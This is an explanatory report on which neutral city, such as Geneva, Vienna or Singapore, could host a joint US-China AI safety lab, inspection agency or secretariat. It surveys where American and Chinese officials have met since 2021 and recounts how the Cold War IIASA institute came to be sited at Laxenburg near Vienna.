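# Neutral host cities for AI bodies acceptable to the United States and China

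## What a neutral host city is and why an AI body might need one

A neutral host city is a city where rival states place a shared institution because neither of them governs it. Geneva and Vienna are the standard examples. Geneva hosts the UN's European headquarters, and Vienna hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA during the Cold War.

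Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such institution. If one were created, its influence would depend largely on the governments of the United States and China. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to UN panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Geneva, Zurich, Vienna and Singapore are the plausible hosts for a body that both countries would join. Switzerland and Austria are legally neutral. Singapore is not, but it works hard to stay on good terms with both powers.

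### What a host state can do to its guest

The host state is the country where an international body has its seat. The body has no border, police force or power station of its own, so it depends on the host's.

A host country's most obvious means of pressure is control of its border. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who planned to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva, and he spoke there in December. Hosts also often provide a cheap building or pay part of the budget, and they can withdraw that support. They can delay a grid connection or customs clearance, which an office of thirty people would survive but a data center might not. The local intelligence service can also spy on the body through its phone lines, landlord and cleaning contractor, and the body will probably never find out.

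A host may also do any of these things on another country's behalf. A small country that depends on a great power for trade, arms or banking is vulnerable to private requests from that power, and the result can look innocent to outsiders, such as a visa that takes five months or a building permit that never arrives.

The usual protection is a headquarters agreement, a treaty between an international body and its host state that sets out the body's privileges and immunities. Typically the police may not enter the premises without permission, the files are off limits, and staff are immune from prosecution for their official acts. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that this status, together with direct contributions from governments, insulates CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from political pressure in a way that no national laboratory can match. That seems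 right, but the United States had a headquarters agreement with the UN in 1988 and still refused Arafat a visa. A treaty makes interference more embarrassing and more damaging to the host, but the host can still interfere. The choice of host therefore matters, and neither the United States nor China would happily leave that role to the other.

### Three kinds of body, with different needs

People who propose an international AI body often mean quite different things by it, and the differences change which city makes sense.

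The first kind of body is a safety lab, an international organization whose own staff do technical research on making advanced AI safe. It is popularly called a "CERN for AI". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first suggested the idea publicly at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, according to *CERN for AI* (2025), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's announcement of a debate in which he took part. Eight years later, the debate's organizers still found the phrase ambiguous. It could mean pooling resources to train frontier models, building socially useful applications, or doing basic safety research, and it could mean one big facility, a network of sites or a shared fund. The choice matters here because no single host state can shut down a network or a fund.

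Chatham House says a lab on one site would need data centers and high-performance computing, privileged access to the companies' best models and training data, and pay and conditions good enough to compete with industry for researchers. Some of this is easier than in physics. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine, whereas an AI cluster can grow server by server, if chips are available.

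Getting access to models is harder. A public lab would probably not own the most capable systems, so it would depend on what companies chose to share. Its researchers would also work further from the companies' teams, so they might not notice problems as early. Companies also worry about leaks, since some safety tests may require a copy of the model. Research on how models work internally may carry less of this risk, because it can often use older models.

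An inspection agency checks whether states or companies keep an AI agreement. Most of its inspections would take place outside the host city, for example in data centers in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. It needs a city with secure premises for its findings and resident diplomats who can argue about them. Spying would do it particular harm, because if one power could read the agency's files on the other, the second power would have strong reason to stop letting inspectors in.

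The idea now has some support from industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that states should have evaluation and verification systems for assessing frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But the methods are unfinished. A year earlier the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had told the Council that countries which do not trust each other need agreements they can verify, and that the necessary software and hardware were still being developed, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). An agency founded soon would therefore need its own researchers to develop its tools, which would make its needs more like the safety lab's.

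A secretariat is a small permanent office that organizes meetings and reports but does no research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works roughly this way, with a small staff in Geneva coordinating scientists who stay at their own universities. A secretariat needs meeting rooms, good flight connections and national missions, which are the permanent offices that states keep in cities with many international organizations. It is the easiest of the three options to move if the host misbehaves.

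### Three meanings of "neutral"

Permanent neutrality is a state's standing legal commitment to stay out of wars and military alliances. The main duties during a war between other states come from two Hague Conventions of 1907, the fifth (on land war) and the thirteenth (on naval war). Under the fifth, the warring sides may not move troops or munitions convoys across neutral territory, recruit fighters there, or set up wireless stations there to communicate with their forces. The neutral state must prevent all of this. Under the thirteenth, the neutral state may not supply either side with warships, ammunition or other war material. It does not have to stop private firms from exporting arms, but if it restricts such exports, or the use of its telegraph lines, it must treat both sides alike.

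These duties apply only during a war. In peacetime, a permanently neutral state mainly has to avoid commitments, such as alliances and foreign bases, that would make neutrality impossible later. The United States and China are competing in peacetime over chips, models and trade, which the law of neutrality barely covers. A Swiss or Austrian government that enforced American chip controls against China would breach neither convention. Legal neutrality is therefore less useful to an AI body than it sounds, at least unless the two powers go to war.

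Non-alignment is a policy of not siding with either rival, without the legal duties of neutrality. A non-aligned government can buy weapons from one power and seek investment from the other. It can also change the policy after an election or a crisis without amending a constitution or breaking a treaty.

The third sense of neutrality is being *seen* as neutral by a particular rival, which no statute can guarantee. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in February 2022 and maintained that it was still legally neutral. That August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, on the ground that Switzerland was no longer neutral. This third sense matters most when choosing a host, and the United States may see a city as neutral when China does not.

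Even a host that meets all three criteria cannot make the body neutral. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The members decided this by vote, and Swiss neutrality did not affect the decision. Chinese negotiators would presumably examine a new body's voting rules at least as closely as its location.

### Five questions to ask of a city

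1. Can both powers' staff enter and work safely? Visas are only part of this. Canadian police arrested the finance chief of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in December 2018 on an American extradition request. A Chinese researcher would want to know whether the host would do the same to her, and how far immunity would cover her outside working hours.
2. Can either power coerce the host? China detained two Canadians within days of that arrest. Trade dependence, arms purchases, banking and security guarantees all give an outside power something to threaten.
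3. Is the site secure against spying? Cities full of diplomats are also full of spies, so the realistic test is whether the body can protect its own rooms, networks and machines, from the host as well as from its members.
4. Are diplomats and related organizations already there? Where both powers keep large missions, a new body can begin work with people who are already in town.
5. Can it get researchers, chips and models? This question is decisive for a safety lab and close to irrelevant for a secretariat. American export controls on advanced chips also give Washington a say over any large cluster, wherever it stands. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has worked out a design for a lab of this kind.

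A city can do well on the first four and fail the fifth. Old diplomatic capitals, for example, acquired their missions and conference halls long before anyone needed an AI cluster.

### What Washington and Beijing have said they want

On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

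Between the two speeches, the United States retreated more broadly from international organizations. A presidential memorandum of January 7, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered departments to leave 35 organizations outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House complained that many of them promoted "global governance" and other programs that conflicted with American sovereignty, as quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

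The list suggests what kind of AI body might survive American politics. It includes the IPCC and the UN University, a research and teaching institution, but not the IAEA or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards. The IPCC and the IAEA are the two models people most often suggest for AI, and the administration withdrew from the IPCC, which has no inspectors, but not from the IAEA, which does. This is only weak evidence that the administration favours inspections, because climate policy explains the IPCC's place on the list well enough, and the memorandum left the review of other memberships open.

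China says it prefers AI governance centered on the UN. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios. According to the UN transcript, he backed a central UN role and welcomed the organization's new scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI. He also criticized "decoupling" and technological barriers, terms Chinese officials generally use to refer to American export controls, among other things. American officials would recognize that a joint lab stocked with advanced chips would help address that complaint.

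China's enthusiasm also has limits. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, and that neither China nor the United States joined them. Beijing has set up its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. China supports the UN as the proper forum, but it might still refuse to admit foreign inspectors to a Chinese data center.

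Public rhetoric has changed little since. On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The next day, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, warned the Security Council about "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for all humanity (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*).

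The two governments are now more willing to deal with each other directly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that, days after those speeches, they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

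That September, Kratsios said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). That position leaves room for talks and narrow bargains with China, but not for a body with authority over American companies. For now, the most likely joint institution is a small secretariat serving the two governments, and a full safety lab looks a long way off.

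### Whether the site matters at all

There is a good case that the choice of host city matters little. If Washington and Beijing want a joint body, they will accept any reasonable site, and if they don't, no site will persuade them. Recent events fit this view fairly well. Xi and Trump visited each other's countries rather than meeting in a neutral city: Xi came to the United States in September 2026, and Trump went to Shenzhen in November for their third meeting of the year, as noted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Location also seems to have had little bearing on which international bodies the United States chose to leave. It is withdrawing from the UN's trade and development body but not from the ITU, though both have their headquarters in Geneva.

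The first half of the argument is weaker than it seems because a summit lasts only days, and each delegation brings its own guards and phones and takes its papers home. A permanent body would keep people, files and perhaps thousands of chips in one place for decades, through changes of government. A US president willing to spend two nights in Shenzhen might still refuse to station American researchers there with access to unreleased models.

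No city can create the will to cooperate. But governments are often willing to join a body if they can be sure that the other side gains no advantage from it, and in those cases the choice of host can decide whether they join. The places where American and Chinese officials have already chosen to meet are some of the better evidence of how often this happens.

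## Where American and Chinese officials have met to discuss AI

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Two years later, they discussed it again in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. These later meetings in their own countries may suggest, but do not prove, that the two governments no longer need a neutral city.

The table below lists the main in-person meetings of senior American and Chinese officials since 2021. It includes meetings that did not cover AI, because the two governments had to agree on a place for those too. It leaves out many routine visits and some rounds of trade talks. Several of the leaders' meetings took place alongside summits of the G20, a group of large economies, or APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies.

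| Date | Place | Who met | Main subject | Why there, if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Anchorage | Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan; senior diplomats Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi | General relations; opened with a public quarrel | Blinken was flying home from Asia |
| October 2021 | Zurich | Sullivan; Yang | Planning a Biden–Xi video summit | Not stated |
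| March 2022 | Rome | Sullivan; Yang | Ukraine | Not stated |
| June 2022 | Luxembourg | Sullivan; Yang | General relations | Not stated |
| November 2022 | Bali | Biden; Xi | General relations | G20 summit |
| January 2023 | Zurich | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen; Vice Premier Liu He | The economy | Liu had been in Davos; Yellen was on her way to Africa |
| May 2023 | Vienna | Sullivan; Wang | Restoring contact after the spy balloon affair | Not stated |
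| June 2023 | Beijing | Blinken; Xi and Wang | Restoring contact | Official visit |
| September 2023 | Malta | Sullivan; Wang | General relations | Wang went on to Moscow |
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden; Xi | Agreed to hold AI talks | APEC summit nearby |
| January 2024 | Bangkok | Sullivan; Wang | Planned the AI talks for spring | Wang was visiting Thailand |
| May 2024 | Geneva | White House, State Department and Chinese foreign ministry officials | **AI** | Not stated |
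| August 2024 | Beijing | Sullivan; Xi and Wang | General relations | Official visit |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden; Xi | Human control of nuclear weapons | APEC summit |
| May 2025 | Geneva | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice Premier He Lifeng | Tariffs | Both also met the Swiss government |
| June 2025 | London | Bessent; He | Rare earths, export controls | He was visiting Britain |
| July 2025 | Stockholm | Bessent; He | Tariff truce | Not stated |
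| September 2025 | Madrid | Bessent; He | TikTok, trade | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Bessent; He | Outline of a trade deal | Southeast Asian summit, which Trump attended |
| October 2025 | Busan | Trump; Xi | Trade deal | APEC summit nearby |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump; Xi | Trade, Taiwan, **AI** | Trump's visit to China |
| September 20, 2026 | New York | Bessent; He | Trade, **AI** | Days before Xi's state visit |
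| September 23–25, 2026 | Washington | Trump; Xi | Trade, **AI** | Xi's state visit |
| November 19, 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump; Xi | Trade, **AI** | APEC summit |
| Mid-December 2026 (expected) | Miami | Trump; Xi | Tariff cuts and truce | G20 summit |

### The Geneva talks of 2024

The AI talks grew out of long, quiet meetings between Sullivan and his Chinese counterparts, including more than eight hours with Wang in Vienna and about twelve in Malta. The meetings were meant to keep the two governments in contact. AI became a separate subject only when Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023.

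The Geneva session lasted a day. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, it focused on military uses of AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department brought technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They held no second round before Biden left office.

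A neutral city could not have fixed that mismatch, which could recur in a permanent body. If the two governments lent staff to a joint secretariat, one might send engineers and the other diplomats.

Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the most concrete result on AI from the Biden years.

### The trade channel

After Trump returned to office, tariffs left little room for AI in talks between the two governments. By April 2025 the American tariff on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and the Chinese tariff on American goods 125%. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng began to reduce them in Geneva that May, and their teams then met in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Trump and Xi completed the deal in South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*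 (2025), China promised to effectively lift its export controls on rare earths and to end its retaliation against American chipmakers.

None of these rounds was an AI dialogue. They matter here because the officials who ran them later took charge of AI as well.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. While they were meeting, Bessent said the talks covered guardrails and that the two sides would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He thought China was interested because the United States was ahead. Days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed on talks between the two governments (Xinhua,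 *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

By July the two governments had announced few details. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, links the new interest to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials in both countries that spring. He also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who argued that talking helps Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and how to exploit them.

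Chinese officials presumably see the same advantage for their own side. That is tolerable in a dialogue, where each side decides what to reveal. In a joint lab, researchers would see each other's work every day, and both governments would have reason to ask their own researchers to report on colleagues from the other country.

American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in New York on September 20. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The agenda also included tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment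 council.

That arrangement differs from the one in Geneva in 2024, when security officials and diplomats held the talks. Economic officials meet often and have more to bargain with. But they can also make concessions on AI safety in exchange for gains in trade, such as soybean sales, and an unrelated tariff dispute could stop the AI talks.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to the term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence".

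As Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was not clear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also promised to work faster on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts saw value in the working groups it set up.

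### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on November 10, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. This is the closest the official agenda has come to the work of a safety lab, though neither side would have to share a model to compare methods.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo, a news aggregator, does not list the guardrails. Bessent gave firmer evidence the next day, when he described the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. That pledge goes further than the one in Lima, which covered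 only nuclear weapons, and it may be most of what "minimum guardrails" means. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the summit, suggests that the leaders still disagreed about anything broader.

The expert round due in November is harder to trace. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, gave no date and suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Her answer suggests the foreign ministry was not in charge. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue.

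As of December 5, there is no public sign that the round took place, and neither government appears to have named a venue. The experts may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the round. A delay is at least as likely. If a venue emerges, it will be informative because experts can meet wherever it is easiest to work, whereas leaders visit each other partly for the ceremony.

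### Unofficial talks

Track-two talks are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states. American and Chinese track-two talks on AI began well before the two governments' official talks. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has taken part in one dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). By September 2026, think tanks and universities were running an informal network of these talks (Ruwitch, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026).

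The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization best known for its work on Middle Eastern conflicts, convened the meetings. The first took place ten months before the US government held its own talks with the Chinese in Geneva.

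The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for senior scientists, met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Two of these four meetings were in China and none were in the United States. American and Chinese researchers also met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research.

Travel difficulties are probably the main reason to meet in a third country. Chinese AI researchers can face long visa checks and questioning at the American border, and the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Americans worry about visiting China because the authorities sometimes bar foreigners from leaving, and a company may not want its staff to take laptops there. Meeting elsewhere avoids many of these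 problems. It also attracts less press, and neither side appears to have been summoned.

Convenience also matters, and organizers of small, short meetings often pick a city that the participants are already visiting. Edelman gave his interview in Geneva because he was there for a UN conference on AI and security.

The track-two talks are a better guide to where a lab could be based than the summits, because most of a lab's staff would be researchers much like those in the talks. Unlike presidents, these researchers have to wait for visas and may have their phones searched at the airport. A lab's staff would face the same risks for years at a time, often with their families.

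### Do neutral cities matter only when relations are bad?

The two governments may use neutral cities when relations are bad and stop using them when their leaders want to host each other. Much of the table fits this pattern. Sullivan's meetings in Zurich and Vienna took place in tense years, and the 2025 tariff talks started in Geneva when tariffs were at their highest. In 2026, with the leaders on friendly terms, all the official talks known to have covered AI took place in the United States or China.

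But the two governments have not always chosen neutral cities when relations were tense. Anchorage hosted one of the worst-tempered meetings of the period, and Blinken went to Beijing in June 2023, four months after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. Officials also met in a neutral city after a thaw between their leaders, holding the AI talks in Geneva six months after Biden hosted Xi in California.

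Most of the third countries were not neutral. Excluding the leaders' own meetings, the table lists thirteen meetings in third countries before 2026. Six were in legally neutral states (Switzerland four times, Austria and Malta once each). Five were in NATO countries, and the other two were in Thailand, an American ally, and non-aligned Malaysia. China sent its chief trade negotiator to London, Stockholm and Madrid, all capitals of NATO members. Evidently, a short meeting only needed to be outside the United States and convenient for both delegations.

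The diplomatic calendar also partly explains the moves in 2026. China was due to host APEC and the United States the G20, and in September each government promised to support the other's summit, according to People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the date of the Washington visit coincided with the UN General Assembly. The leaders' choice to exchange visits is a real change, but two of their four meetings planned for the year were attached to summits that would have happened anyway.

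When relations are bad, American and Chinese officials find it politically difficult to visit each other's capitals, so they look for somewhere else to meet. They have often chosen a neutral city, though they have rarely required one.

### From a two-day meeting to a permanent seat

These meetings may also be a poor guide to choosing a permanent seat, which would have to serve for decades. Leaders can take turns hosting, but a lab with a data center could not move between California and Shenzhen every six months. It would have to settle in one place, and the government that did not host it would be at a disadvantage throughout.

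The United States and China have already created a standing body, the Board of Trade, to negotiate tariff cuts. It held its first meeting by video on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The AI incident channel could work in a similar way, with an office in each capital and a secure line between them. The United States and the Soviet Union chose that design in 1987 for their nuclear risk reduction centers, which exchanged notices of missile launches and other military information. If the AI dialogue remains a series of calls and visits, it may never need a host city.

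Inspections and compliance disputes are harder to manage from two capitals. In the 1970s the Americans and Soviets set up a joint commission to handle complaints about their arms control treaties. It met regularly in Geneva, even though Nixon had visited Moscow in 1972 and Brezhnev came to Washington in 1973. The United States and China could likewise hold friendly summits in their capitals and do routine work on AI in a neutral city.

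The table also shows how quickly relations can change. In less than six years the two governments went from a public quarrel in Anchorage to a friendly summit in California, then to tariffs above 100%, and then to an exchange of visits. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a lab founded because of that friendship could still be buying its first chips by then. If the lab were in the United States or China, its foreign staff would be living under a government that might no longer want them. American and Soviet scientists had the same worry when they planned a joint research institute during the Cold War, and they put it outside Vienna.

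## The American–Soviet research institute at Laxenburg, near Vienna

Twelve scientific bodies from East and West, led by the American and Soviet academies of sciences, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in October 1972. The institute occupies a former Habsburg summer palace in Laxenburg, a small town about 15 kilometers south of Vienna. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study a complicated system, such as a river basin or a country's energy supply, as a whole, so that officials can compare policies before trying them.

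Until the late 1980s, IIASA was one of very few permanent places where policy researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain could work together, according to the publisher's description of *The Power of Systems*, Eglė Rindzevičiūtė's history of the institute. IIASA is probably the closest precedent for an AI safety lab shared by the United States and China.

### Six years of negotiation

The idea for the institute came from Lyndon Johnson's White House. In 1966 his officials were looking for ways to "build bridges" to the Soviet bloc, and one committee suggested an East–West university in Eastern Europe or Austria that would teach subjects such as management. Johnson liked the idea, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, feared it would undercut the American refusal to recognize East Germany. His objection delayed the project until December, when Johnson put McGeorge Bundy, his former national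 security adviser, in charge of it.

*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives a detailed account of what followed. Alan McDonald worked at IIASA and relied mostly on American documents, so the account covers the Soviet side in less detail.

Bundy's counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy head of the Soviet state committee for science and technology and son-in-law of the premier, Alexei Kosygin. Bundy visited Moscow in the spring of 1967. In his written report on the trip, which he later circulated widely, he left out the White House's political motive and argued for the institute purely on the ground that industrial countries shared problems they could usefully study together. McDonald thinks the negotiators needed both arguments, and that the project would probably have failed if it had offered only a political bridge or only good research.

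The project nearly failed over East Germany, which the Soviets wanted included but neither Washington nor Bonn recognized. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans pulled out of a planning meeting in Sussex at the last moment because of tension over Berlin. The negotiators avoided the question of recognition by making academies and similar bodies the members instead of governments, though governments still provided the money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, gave the American money to the National Academy of Sciences, which is formally private. Non-governmental membership also kept the Soviet foreign ministry largely out of the project, which gave Gvishiani more freedom.

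The talks survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August. The next summer, Bundy, Gvishiani and a few others settled several large questions during a walk in the woods in Moscow, according to a 1992 talk by Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist who advised Bundy and became IIASA's first director. They agreed that the institute would work in English, as Gvishiani suggested, and that it would have an American director and a Soviet council chair. They also chose Britain as the site, but that part of the deal collapsed.

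Bundy had served two Democratic presidents, and after Richard Nixon took office, Philip Handler, the National Academy's president, replaced him as chief American negotiator. The final charter gave each bloc an effective veto. The two superpowers would each pay a third of the budget, and the other members would split the rest equally, so Bulgaria paid as much as Japan. A 1970 plan set the total at $3 million a year, while Raiffa remembered $2 million from each superpower. He later called it a "terrible error" to assume that contributions would be easy to raise once the institute had proved itself. The institute's founders lost power, and their successors felt less attached to it.

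### Subjects both sides could share

The negotiators agreed early to exclude military and strategic topics. They argued about almost everything else, including the name. The Soviets objected to "advanced industrialized societies" and then to "common problems". Raiffa proposed "applied systems analysis" because, he said, "nobody will know what it means".

The Soviets preferred research on methods, which was politically safe, while Western negotiators thought the institute would be pointless without practical applications. Raiffa toured the members' capitals collecting suggestions. No project had every member's support, so he picked a portfolio that included something each member wanted, along with a methods group that researchers could move to if governments interfered in other projects. He also favored long-range questions, which governments were less likely to meddle in.

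Some subjects were still too sensitive. The Americans wanted a project on population, but Gvishiani warned that it would cause trouble at home, where population growth counted as a capitalist problem. Three years later Soviet reviewers complained that IIASA had nothing on population, and the two men added it to a new project on food. In 1974 the council rejected Raiffa's plan to host a summer of informal modeling for the law of the sea negotiations. Twenty years later it strongly supported research connected to climate negotiations. Members evidently became less nervous with experience, though the end of the Cold War must have helped.

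### How Laxenburg won

American negotiators did not want the institute in Vienna. In 1967 Western contacts told Bundy that Vienna and other neutral sites had too few researchers, and for several years the Americans pushed for London and Paris. In 1969 Bundy's team sent a questionnaire to American academics, and those who commented on location ranked Vienna very low.

By Raiffa's account, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria all offered sites, and McDonald adds West Germany. Raiffa blamed the loss of the British site on Britain's expulsion of about a hundred Soviet officials in September 1971, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Gvishiani's team was already pressing for Vienna in May 1970. The Soviets argued that Vienna was close, neutral and cheap to live in, that it had other international organizations, good cultural life and few strikes, and that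 the Austrian government was offering facilities and tax breaks.

By October 1971 only Austria and France were still competing. France offered historic buildings at Fontainebleau that NATO had recently vacated. When the planners asked whether they could put up blackboards, install computers and build a library, they learned that everything had to stay as it was. Renovation estimates kept rising, and France withdrew the offer early in 1972. It continued to look for alternatives and at one stage promised a new building in Lyon or Marseille.

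Taxes then became the main obstacle. Austria offered the institute exemptions from taxes and customs duties. France could match them only through a treaty between governments, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one that involved East Germany. France suggested that Poland and Italy sign on everyone's behalf. The United States accepted this, but West Germany refused because even that treaty would imply recognition of East Germany.

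Raiffa remembered the French offering Bonn a better trade deal in return for its support, and he was so confident France would win that he started learning French. According to McDonald, Handler and Gvishiani had been close to agreeing on Vienna since March 1972, but they kept it private to preserve their bargaining position and give France time to improve its bid. Raiffa may not have known this. A working group formally chose Laxenburg on September 6, in a divided vote. As far as Raiffa knew, this was the only real vote in the institute's first twenty years; the council decided everything else by consensus.

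Austria offered the palace, the tax privileges, and enough money to make Laxenburg much cheaper than a French site. Albert van Jaarsveld, a later director, said in *Global Solutions for Global Problems* that the founders chose Laxenburg because the government was generous with the palace. The building was dilapidated when the committee saw it. Researchers moved into most of it in 1973, and the restoration finished in 1976.

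Some of the smaller promises failed. Austria had offered the director an apartment in another palace, which turned out to belong to the education ministry. It offered a swimming pool, sauna and tennis courts instead, until Austrian universities asked why they were not getting any. The embarrassed government ended up paying three years of membership dues it was supposed to be exempt from. A lab choosing a host today would be wise to get the host's commitments, such as electricity supply, in writing.

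Neutrality mattered less in the choice of Laxenburg than the institute's later reputation suggests. Gvishiani had first agreed to Britain, a NATO member, and a French site remained a serious possibility until the end. Switzerland, equally neutral, did not reach the final round. Neutrality was one of many Soviet reasons for choosing Austria, and all sides welcomed the symbolism afterwards. But McDonald attributes the final decision to cost and to Austria's ability to grant tax exemptions without a treaty.

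### Recruiting scientists to a small town

The founders planned for 60 to 80 senior scientists at first and perhaps 200 later. Raiffa doubted he could persuade good Western researchers to move to Austria permanently. Every permanent Western post would also have required a permanent Eastern one, and he had no way of judging Eastern candidates in such a new field. He therefore offered only fixed-term contracts, usually for a year or two. The Soviets wanted a minimum of two years, but Gvishiani accepted less after several Soviet appointments went disastrously.

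The institute's salaries followed French, Italian and West German levels, which meant a raise for British and Eastern European recruits and a pay cut for Americans. The NSF therefore financed a fund to top up some American salaries, and West Germany and Japan did the same for their own researchers.

Raiffa's early recruits included George Dantzig, a founder of mathematical optimization, the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who won a Nobel Prize in 1975, and the ecologist Buzz Holling. Each famous recruit made the next one easier to get. Dantzig and Holling also brought some of their best students and younger colleagues, who did much of the work. Before the site decision, the National Academy had surveyed American scientists about France and Austria, and many who preferred France would not accept Austria as a second choice. Some, mainly Jewish scientists, worried about antisemitism there.

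Raiffa insisted on approving every Soviet staff member, while Moscow wanted to decide whom it sent. After about six months of argument, they agreed that Moscow would submit long lists of candidates and extend them if Raiffa found nobody suitable. By the end of his term in 1975, he could also recruit people who were not on the lists.

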